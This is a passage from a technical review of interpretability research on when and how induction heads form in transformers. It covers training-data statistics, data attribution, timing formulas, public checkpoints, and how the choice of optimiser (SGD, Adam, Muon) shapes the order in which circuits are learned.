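A single gap gives $R=1$. Ten equally common gaps from 1 to 10 give 0.34, and ten from 11 to 20 give 0.14. The formula follows from the first steps of gradient descent. Untrained attention spreads over the whole sequence, so a long sequence strengthens the link to the right token less than a short one, which is why $q_\ell$ is divided by $\ell$. Sequences with different gaps all strengthen attention to the token after the trigger, but each gap has a different middle, so the positional links don't accumulate. With several possible triggers, each receives only part of the training signal, so the threshold for $R$ is inversely proportional to the number of triggers.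 When $R$ is well below the threshold, the model learns the induction rule. When it is well above, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps.

In all these training sets, the same token follows the trigger both times, so the trigger is perfectly reliable. Neither frequency nor reliability measures where the repeats occur. Ordinary prose rarely has fixed gaps between repeats, which may be why this shortcut doesn't prevent induction heads from forming in language models. The proof covers only a one-layer model trained with a single large gradient step for each set of weights. Each token's input already includes its predecessor, so the proof doesn't explain how the previous-token head forms, which is half of the problem in a real transformer.

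Memorisation is another alternative to forming an induction head. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, generated sequences from $K$ Markov chains, each a fixed table of probabilities for moving between ten states. A two-layer transformer can predict the next state by identifying which chain produced the sequence and using that chain's table, stored in its weights. It can also form an induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which also works for chains that were not in the training data.

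The network memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94 and formed an induction head when there were more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed the head early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps, with little in between.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with every chain added. Once one circuit predicts better, the network gives its output more weight, which shrinks the gradient that reaches the other. The parts of a single circuit also increase each other's gradients, so a small early lead can decide which circuit wins. They tested this explanation by changing how quickly each circuit forms. Slowing the growth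 of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorising easier, raised it tenfold.

An induction head that forms first may still disappear. When the training data contained between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network formed an induction head and later replaced it with memorised tables, which predict the training data better. Above roughly 7,000 chains, the network could no longer store the tables. This upper limit is an extrapolation, because the switch takes too long to observe near it. Another method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

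*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains whether a one-layer model memorises or generalises by how fast it learns to do each. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a model that switches between predicting from the context and predicting from its weights to explain why learning from the context can appear and then fade. Nguyen and Reddy warn that their explanation may not carry over to large models, which may contain many subcircuits, or to natural tasks, where memorising and generalising are hard to tell apart.

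Training on Markov chains also shows that a statistic can help an induction head start forming even if the finished circuit doesn't use it. In a random ten-state chain, the probability of returning to the same state after two steps averages 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. Attending to the previous state therefore reduces the loss a little from the beginning, before any later head uses the result. When Gibson and colleagues removed this bias by redrawing the second-to-last state, previous-token attention at first grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

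### Tracing a head back to its training samples

All these researchers chose a statistic in advance and varied it. It is also possible to start from a finished head and look for the training samples that strengthened it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimate the influence of a sample $z$ on a head as

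$$-\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

where $\theta$ contains only the head's own weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head does its job and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. This approximates how $f$ would change if the sample counted slightly more in training.

The samples with the most influence on induction heads were full of repetition: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and gibberish that repeated the same few letters. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models, ignoring high-influence samples (up to 10% of all samples) delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. The models still reached similar final scores, so the high-influence samples mostly affected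 how fast the heads formed.

The influential samples were spread evenly over training and did not cluster around the time the heads formed. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with others from earlier or later in training, and these worked too. When they instead ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window, the induction scores still rose. They conclude that the heads develop by steady accumulation and that no special set of documents triggers them.

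The 95% result is less surprising given how much text Pythia processes at each step. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 5% of the sequences still contain about 100,000 tokens. In the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, roughly 40% of tokens complete a repeated pair at this context length, counted with GPT-2's tokenizer. That leaves about 40,000 examples of successful copying per step. The experiment is good evidence that the heads don't depend on a few decisive documents, but it doesn't show that they could form with little repetition.

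The timing of the data can still matter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, gave extra weight to repeated patterns at different points in training. This made induction heads form faster, and the effect was significantly larger when the circuit was just starting to develop than earlier. That result fits with the finding that useful samples are equally common throughout training, because a model benefits from them more once part of the circuit exists.

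### From induction to facts and other circuits

Repetition helps with factual recall too, but across the whole training set rather than within one context. In the invented biographies of Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, the plateau was shorter with fewer people because each person came up more often. Repeating a fact within one context may even be counterproductive, because an induction head can then copy the answer and leave less error for the recall circuit to correct.

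In a limited check, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential samples and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text during training raised induction scores by 10–16% in the four Pythia models. They also tested general abilities in three of the models and found no discernible difference on PopQA, a set of factual questions. So data that helped induction apparently did not help the mechanism behind factual recall. But the test was meant to detect damage, and such small models store few facts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

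For most circuits, nobody knows which statistic of the training data to measure. Induction and facts are exceptions. For induction, it's clear from the task that one should count how often A recurs and how often B then follows, and for facts, one can count how often each fact appears. But for indirect object identification, the skill in the John and Mary example, the relevant number might be how often text contains sentences of exactly this form, or how often a name that has just been repeated is unlikely to come next. These could differ enormously in the same corpus, and one can't tell from the circuit which of them drove its formation. Even for induction, the obvious counts didn't capture the variety of gaps or the slight tendency of a Markov chain to return to an earlier state.

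A statistic may also help at one stage of training and hurt at another. Lee and colleagues found that training on opening brackets at first helped a Pythia model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon began to hurt as the model learned to distinguish them. A fixed boundary like the one for frequency and reliability can't describe this change.

With attribution, researchers don't have to guess the statistic. Chen and colleagues also used it on previous-token heads, where removing or repeating the influential samples again changed how quickly the heads formed. They applied it to OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters too, but didn't retrain those models to check the result. Attribution works only after someone has found the component and devised a score for what it does, so it can't predict a circuit that nobody has identified. It also requires both the training data and the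 weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models.

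## Predicting when the circuit forms, and how far the formula reaches

Repetition in the data affects whether induction heads form at all. Two ordinary settings of the training run go a long way towards predicting when. The batch size $B$ is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues estimate that the heads start to form after

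$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. (An early version of their paper had different exponents.) Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so by then the model has read $N=e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$ tokens. Doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. A bigger update therefore teaches the model more, but not in proportion to the extra text.

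### The fit

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of web text, and saved 30 checkpoints per model. For the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score among its heads at each checkpoint and fitted three straight segments to the curve. The formation point is where the nearly flat first segment meets the second and the score starts to rise.

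Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, and excluding them left 29 models. Six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, brought the total to 35. A linear regression on the logarithms of $U$, $B$ and $C$ gave the constants.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both numbers contain the product $BC$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million tokens, so even a mediocre formula would score well. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is harder. When Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula based on two settings chosen before training starts.

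Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed for the circuit to form. Its estimated exponent is −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Across that interval, a model a hundred times larger could need anywhere from about half as many updates to nearly twice as many. Above 350 million parameters, the only evidence is from four Pythia models, all with the same batch and context size. A strong effect of size is unlikely up to 7 billion parameters, but a moderate one is possible.

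Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the configurations with three random seeds each. The seeds agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 16% at most. The averages also show where the formula fits badly:

| Batch | Context | Updates to formation, average of three seeds | Updates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
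| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

Several of these gaps are much larger than the differences between seeds, so the errors are systematic. Refitting the formula to these runs alone changes the batch exponent from 0.37 to 0.47 and the context exponent from 0.62 to 0.59.

### Two worked cases

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters and found almost no induction at update 512, where the best head scored 0.019. At the next public checkpoint, update 1,000, the score was 0.93. The heads therefore started to form at least 30% later than predicted. This error is small for a formula covering such a wide range of settings,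 but it matters to someone deciding which checkpoints to save.

For a larger run, with batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives about 130 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the batch is twice as large and the context four times as long as in any model used to fit the formula.

The batch exponent is the weakest part of the formula. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should cut the number of updates needed by 40%, but in the three-seed runs it cut them by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues note that the formation point hardly moves above a batch size of about 128. They connect this with the critical batch size, the point beyond which averaging over more sequences barely improves the gradient estimate. If batch size stopped mattering altogether at 128, the larger run would need about 360 updates and 6 billion tokens, nearly three times the original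 prediction. For Pythia, the same assumption gives about 840 updates, between the two checkpoints where the heads did appear.

Increasing context size may also stop helping. Doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of updates needed by 11%, while the formula implies 35%. In another set of runs, with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest contexts seemed to delay formation. Longer contexts contain more repetition and put more tokens into each update, but they also make the right token harder to find. The plateau theory of Zucchet and colleagues includes only the last effect, so it predicts that longer sequences always lengthen the plateau. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this effect dominates once the benefits of longer contexts run out, though they aren't sure that the reversal is systematic.

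The extrapolation also contradicts itself. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for when the model's top prediction on repeated random text starts to be correct. In their runs, this always happened after the rise in prefix matching. But for the larger run, this formula gives about 100 updates, so the model would start copying correctly before its induction heads began to form. At least one of the two formulas must therefore fail before it reaches the scale of the larger run.

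Another difficulty is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which large training runs often raise gradually over the first thousand updates or more. The heads would have to form while the rate was still a small fraction of its full value.

### Forecasting from inside a run

The formula predicts the same formation time for every run with the same settings. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and copying appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 updates into training. To predict the differences, Howe tracked the strongest previous-token head in the first layer. Its score passed 0.10 about 975 updates before copying appeared, and the runs passed that mark in almost the same order as they later learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but they crossed it only 50 updates before copying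 appeared.

Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time, which runs from when the previous-token head passes the mark to when the circuit forms. The warning was steadier as a proportion of the total time to formation. Over 80 runs, the head typically passed the mark 84% of the way to formation, so multiplying the time when it passes by 1.19 gives a forecast. Howe then fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the passing time in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where the circuit formed within that range in all five runs.

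The signal can also give false positives. Howe built an artificial language in which knowing the previous token helps prediction even without repetition, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. All ten produced the signal. The false positives disappeared when copying also had to improve slightly at the same time. Natural text probably resembles this language, because earlier words help predict the next one even without repetition.

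To use the method on another circuit, a developer would need to know which component forms first and have some runs in which the circuit could not form, to measure false alarms. Howe points out that frontier developers typically have a single run and no such runs to compare it with. For most of the capabilities that worry people, nobody has identified the component that forms first.

### Which public checkpoints are early enough

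Checking a prediction about timing requires at least one checkpoint from before the heads form and another soon after.

| Models | Earliest public checkpoints | State of induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters | Updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then 1,000 | Forms between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens in the smaller sizes |
| OLMo 1B | 2 or 4 billion tokens, depending on the version | Strong copying appears between 8 and 12 billion tokens |
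| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens, then about 21 billion | Absent at the first, present at the second |
| OLMo-3-7B | Untrained, then 4.2 billion tokens | Not measured in these studies |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | Already present |
| Apertus-8B | 210 billion tokens | Not measured in these studies, but probably long since formed |

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) looked for large open models with many checkpoints, and the largest it used were Pythia 12B and OLMo-2 13B. Only Pythia has closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training. OLMo-3 and Apertus lack checkpoints for most of early training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the checkpoint schedules for both families, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also gives the one for OLMo-3.

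Aoyama and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in rejecting OLMo's checkpoints as too late. Howe measured how much the loss falls when random text repeats, and counted a fall of 2 nats as copying. In an early OLMo model, the fall was only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens but had passed the threshold by 12 billion. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates induction in a later 1-billion-parameter OLMo to about 10 billion tokens, although one of its tables shows a single induction head qualifying by 2 billion.

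Each OLMo update covers 2 to 4 million tokens, and at that size the formula predicts that induction heads form after roughly 1 billion tokens. Part of the gap between prediction and observation comes from comparing the start of a rise with a higher threshold. But in Pythia the whole rise happened between two checkpoints 1 billion tokens apart, while in OLMo the copying was still weak after 8 billion. Neither Howe nor Xu tested the cause, which could be the data, the learning rate or its warm-up. If the delay also occurs in OLMo-3, the heads might still be forming at its 4.2-billion-token checkpoint.

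Correctly predicting when induction heads form would not identify which heads perform induction at the end of training. Xu compared the first induction heads to appear in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE with those in the finished models, and only about a third of the combined set belonged to both groups. In Pythia, removing three early heads initially cut accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points. By the end of training, they attended mostly to the first token, and removing them made no difference. One of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads instead came to attend to the previous copy of the current token, and the model still relied on it for copying. Xu studied only one training run per model, so the rate of turnover may vary between runs.

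### Induction in larger open models

Researchers can test whether the small-model account still holds using a model's finished weights, without early checkpoints. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank the vector of one token by a few percent and followed the effect through Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. On repeated random strings, all three models linked each token to the one that had followed it earlier, and this link built up gradually over many layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the MLPs contributed about as much to it as the attention heads did. The two-head circuit from the copper example describes a step in this process, but probably not all of it.

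The effect of removing a model's strongest induction heads varies widely between models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest eliminated 3.6% of the gain from copying in GPT-2-large, 4.7% in GPT-2-medium, and 63.7% in the most sensitive model. So a model's strongest induction heads may form when predicted and still account for little of that gain.

Pythia may also be atypical of newer models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, which matter for tasks such as translation. Removing the token-copying heads left Llama-2-7B's performance on synonyms unchanged, but it damaged Pythia's performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. This may be because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so the two kinds of head may not have separated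 yet in Pythia. Pythia may therefore be a poor guide to what induction heads become after longer training, even though it is the best family for studying when they form.

At 70 billion parameters, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a more abstract relative of induction in Llama-3-70B. The prompt contains two examples of a pattern, such as A B A, made of random tokens, and then an incomplete third with new tokens. The model completed it correctly 95% of the time. By copying the outputs of individual heads from one prompt into another, Yang and colleagues identified three stages:

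1. Symbol abstraction heads work out which role each token plays in the pattern.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict the next role from the earlier examples.
3. Retrieval heads find the token that fills this role in the incomplete example.

The prefix-matching score barely predicts which heads belong to the middle stage, with a correlation of 0.13 across all the heads in the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary and symbolic induction heads are separate sets. Most heads probably score low on both measures, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out a few heads that do both jobs. Still, finding the ordinary induction heads would not be enough to locate the symbolic ones.

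*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the three stages recur in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lack robust symbol abstraction heads. The mechanism may therefore need a large model, whereas ordinary induction needs only two layers.

Model size is probably not the obstacle, at least for the first stage. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on a similar task, and symbol abstraction heads formed. The result depended on the variety of the data. To measure this effect, Li and Webb swapped the model's internal representation of one pattern for that of another and counted how often the answer changed to match. With 100 different tokens,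 the answer changed 5% of the time when there were two patterns to learn and 95% of the time when there were ten. This comparison did not involve batch size or context size, the only inputs to the timing formula.

For the other two stages, where Llama-3-70B used symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, the small models kept the two candidate tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream. They rotated these subspaces according to the pattern, which moved the right token into the output. A researcher who had studied only the small models would have predicted the first stage in Llama-3-70B correctly but not the other two.

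### Changes after pretraining

The timing formula describes models trained from random weights on ordinary text, so it doesn't cover later training on worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers. A model that already has thousands of working heads may not go through a plateau.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after such training in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly each connection between components affects the output, kept the most important ones, and counted a head as new if it appeared only in the later circuit. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions added many heads. About half appeared within 100 updates, and most of them lasted. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, added fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

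The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, removing them lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten of the heads added by training on worked solutions did bring scores close to zero, but in the smaller of the other two models, so did removing heads involved in trivia questions. Scores can collapse like this because the model needs those heads for every task.

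A head that newly enters the circuit may have existed since pretraining and become important only for the new task. Park and colleagues didn't track induction heads specifically, so their results don't show whether later training builds new copying circuits or repurposes old ones. Outside researchers could study this with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which has public checkpoints every 60 updates during its later training.

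## How the choice of optimiser changes the order and abruptness of learning

The formula for when induction heads form has no term for the optimiser, and much of the theory of plateaus assumes plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models hardly ever use. Most have used Adam, and some have recently switched to Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. If the optimiser affects whether the parts of a model form one after another or all together, findings from training with one optimiser may not hold for another.

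### Three update rules

Let $W$ be a weight matrix, $G$ its gradient on the current batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient:

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,G$$

Adam keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient and another, $R$, of its squared entries. It rescales each weight's step separately, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

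$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{R}+\epsilon}$$

AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. If $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, Muon leaves them out:

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

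Every component of the step then has strength 1. Muon only approximates this, because the exact calculation is slow. Developers typically use Adam for the token embeddings and other parameters that are not hidden-layer matrices, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

For example, the gradient $\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$ has singular values 4 and 1. On the first step, Adam computes both of its averages from the same gradient, so its update depends only on the sign of each entry.

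| Optimiser | First step, up to the learning rate | Strength along the two components |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 and 1 |
| Adam | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |

Adam's step here includes none of the weaker component. If the matrix had 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Adam and Muon would take the same step. Adam's effect on a component therefore depends on how that component is spread over individual weights, which makes Adam hard to analyse.

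### Adam shortens the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on their regression task, with one relevant token among $T$ and $d$ numbers per token. The model had one layer and one head, and they tuned the learning rate by hand for each optimiser. The number of training steps before the loss dropped followed

$$\text{SGD: } 6.42\,d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07}, \qquad \text{Adam: } 1.45\,d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57}$$

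Doubling the sequence length $T$ makes the plateau 2.1 times as long with SGD but 1.5 times as long with Adam. For $d=64$, the two formulas imply that SGD takes about 30 times as long as Adam at $T=16$ and 60 times as long at $T=64$. The SGD exponent for $T$ matches the theory's value of 1, but the SGD exponent for $d$ does not match the theory's value of 0.5.

Zucchet and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on associative recall, the task that needs an induction head. But they trained the models for that task with Adam, and the skill still appeared suddenly. So although Adam shortens the time before a skill appears, it doesn't make learning gradual.

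A common explanation for Adam's speed is that its steps depend mostly on the signs of the gradients and little on their size. In the two-part model of a plateau, where the output is $uv$, each part's gradient is tiny at first, but a rule that uses only the sign would move both parts at full speed from the start. If both begin at 0.01, their product reaches 0.1 after 0.31 units of time and 0.9 after 0.94. Starting at 0.001 changes these times by less than 0.01, so the long plateau disappears. Zucchet and colleagues instead cite work that attributes Adam's advantage to the curvature of the loss.

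Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, tested how much of Adam's advantage signs can account for. They trained language models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and tuned each optimiser extensively. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Optimiser | Perplexity on held-out text | Share of the gap between SGD and Adam closed |
|---|---|---|
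| SGD with momentum | 53.62 | 0% |
| The same, with a cap on the gradient's overall size | 37.76 | 50% |
| SignSGD, which takes the sign of each batch's gradient | 36.78 | 53% |
| Signum, which takes the sign of a running average | 23.23 | 96% |
| Adam | 21.86 | 100% |

Taking the sign of the gradient therefore works well only after averaging gradients over batches. Without averaging, it helps about as much as clipping SGD's gradients. Even Signum, which does average, is slower than Adam, which reaches the same perplexity with three quarters of the training. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show when any circuit formed.

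Gradient noise may be why training with Adam still has a plateau. Early in training, the useful part of the gradient can be much smaller than the random variation between batches. If it is a hundredth of the size, Adam's average step in the useful direction is only about a hundredth of a full step. That average step grows as the useful part of the gradient grows, and the same feedback produces a plateau under SGD.

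Sign updates can also help without batch noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, describe an earlier finding that Adam still outperforms gradient descent when every step uses the whole dataset, and that sign updates can close most of the gap between the two.

Li and colleagues' analysis shows that learning with sign gradient descent can still happen in stages. They trained a small transformer to classify examples made of one informative patch and one noise patch. In their simulation, the value weights started fitting the noise within two steps. The query and key weights aligned by step 10, and attention became concentrated only after step 40. The model memorised the noise, so its training loss fell quickly while its test loss stayed high. Training with Adam gave similar results.

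### One component at a time, or all at once

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the order in which models learn under gradient descent and under an idealised Muon, which has no momentum and computes $UV^\top$ exactly. They begin with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearities, so its output depends only on the product of two weight matrices. The training data determine what this product should be, and it splits into components with singular values $s$. If training starts from very small weights in very small steps, the strength $\sigma$ of each component follows

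$$\text{gradient descent: } \sigma' = 2\sigma(s-\sigma), \qquad \text{idealised Muon: } \sigma=\min(t^2,\,s)$$

Each component is a product of two factors, like $uv$. Under gradient descent, a factor grows at a rate proportional to $s-\sigma$ and to the other factor, so a strong component grows faster than a weak one. Under the idealised Muon, every unfinished factor grows at rate 1, whatever the size of its gradient.

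Suppose the two components have singular values 4 and 1, and each factor starts at 0.01 under gradient descent and at practically zero under Muon:

| Time | Gradient descent, target 4 | Gradient descent, target 1 | Idealised Muon, target 4 | Idealised Muon, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
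| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Time means something different for each optimiser, so only the order of learning and the shape of the curves are comparable. With gradient descent, the loss, $\tfrac12(4-\sigma_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-\sigma_2)^2$, falls from 8.5 to about 0.5 by time 2. It then barely changes for another 1.5 units of time because the network is near a saddle point, where it has learned the strong component but the gradient on the weak one is still tiny. Under Muon, both components grow together from the start, the weaker one finishes first, and the loss has no second plateau.

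Learning the strongest component first can help a model generalise, but only if the model should rely on that component. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with one extra pixel whose position also indicated the digit. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for longer than the one trained with Muon, which soon used both, and SGD gave better accuracy on images without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, where SGD learned the pixel first.

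### Heads in sequence or together

They next analyse a one-layer model with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each prompt contains examples of a linear function, and the model has to apply that function to a new input. A head's strength is the product of its key, query and value weights, so it contributes only if all three are non-zero.

If the inputs have variance $\lambda$ along some direction and the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, gradient descent takes about $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ units of time to learn the corresponding head. With variances of 4 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it learns the first head after about 6 units of time and the second after about 100, so the loss falls in two separate steps. Under the idealised Muon, all three factors of both heads grow at the same constant rate. With long prompts, the factors stop growing when they reach size $\lambda^{-1/3}$,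 which takes 0.63 units of time for the first head and 1 for the second.

The proof assumes that the initial weights line up with the directions in the data. In simulations without this assumption, the heads still developed together under Muon. In another simulation, with 20 heads but only two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while Muon activated all 20. If language models behave the same way, removing one head at a time would reveal less about a model trained with Muon, because other heads would perform the same function.

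However, none of these heads needs another head's output. The theorem covers how separate heads are learned one after another, but not how a circuit across two layers forms.

### A test on unseen sequences

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, two heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence moves around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, could give 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested whether it could also predict sequences with a skip of −2.

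The model trained with SGD predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as a skip of 2, but the model trained with Muon predicted it poorly. The SGD model relied more on one head, and its weights had low effective rank. The Muon model used its two heads more equally.

An induction head would solve this task for any skip. The sequences are 80 tokens long and repeat after at most eight tokens, so after the first cycle the model only has to copy what followed the current number last time. The Muon model evidently wasn't relying on a general rule like this. It is unclear whether the SGD model was, because Dragutinović and colleagues compare losses and weights, not prefix-matching scores. The SGD model could instead have learned to work out the skip and add it to the current number.

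Their further checks show how narrow the result is:

| Change to the set-up | SGD on the unseen skip | Muon on the unseen skip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Good | Poor |
| Three or four heads per layer | Good | Poor |
| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 for Muon | Not part of this check | Poor |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | Poor | Poor |
| Layer normalisation | Poor | Poor |
| MLPs | Poor | Poor |

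Language models normally have all of the last three, and any one of them was enough to remove SGD's advantage. Adam and AdamW also failed in the original set-up. Introducing the skips gradually didn't help Muon. Switching on the weights gradually, one head at a time, helped AdamW, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters, but how well this worked varied a great deal with the learning rate.

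The main comparison also has a gap in its learning-rate results. Dragutinović and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on the digit task, but give results for only one with Muon on the counting task. Using a single default rate can make the worse optimiser look better, because the best rate can differ between optimisers. In *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Muon worked best at a learning rate of around 0.0003 in models with 350 million parameters, while AdamW needed 0.001 for all the linear-attention variants.

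### What this means for models trained with Muon

Stage-by-stage learning may therefore result partly from gradient descent, and not only from transformers or their data. This could limit how well older results apply to frontier models, since Dragutinović and colleagues point out that some models, including DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, was also trained with a variant of Muon. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that the parts of an induction circuit form in a fixed order, but that order could also be different in these models.

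Results with Adam are a reason for caution in extending these findings to induction heads. In simplified networks where each component has its own weights, sign updates, a simplified form of Adam, follow exactly the same path as idealised Muon, with no saddle points. Yet induction heads still form abruptly in transformers trained with Adam. They may also form abruptly with Muon, since it amplifies batch noise along with the useful signal. Adam also failed the counting task but still produces induction heads, so failing that task doesn't mean an optimiser can't produce them.

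Evidence also suggests that Muon learns better features than Adam. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. The Muon models had lower perplexity on text with typing errors, for every type of error tested. They also did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, even though Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all the models with Adam. In the smaller model, the activations used the equivalent of 16 directions per layer on average with Muon and 11 with Adam. The language comparison excluded SGD because it trains such models poorly.

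These results fit those of Dragutinović and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both papers find that Muon spreads learning over more directions. This helps when a task consists of many separate things to learn, such as the associations needed for factual recall, and may hurt when one shared rule would cover the whole task, as with induction.

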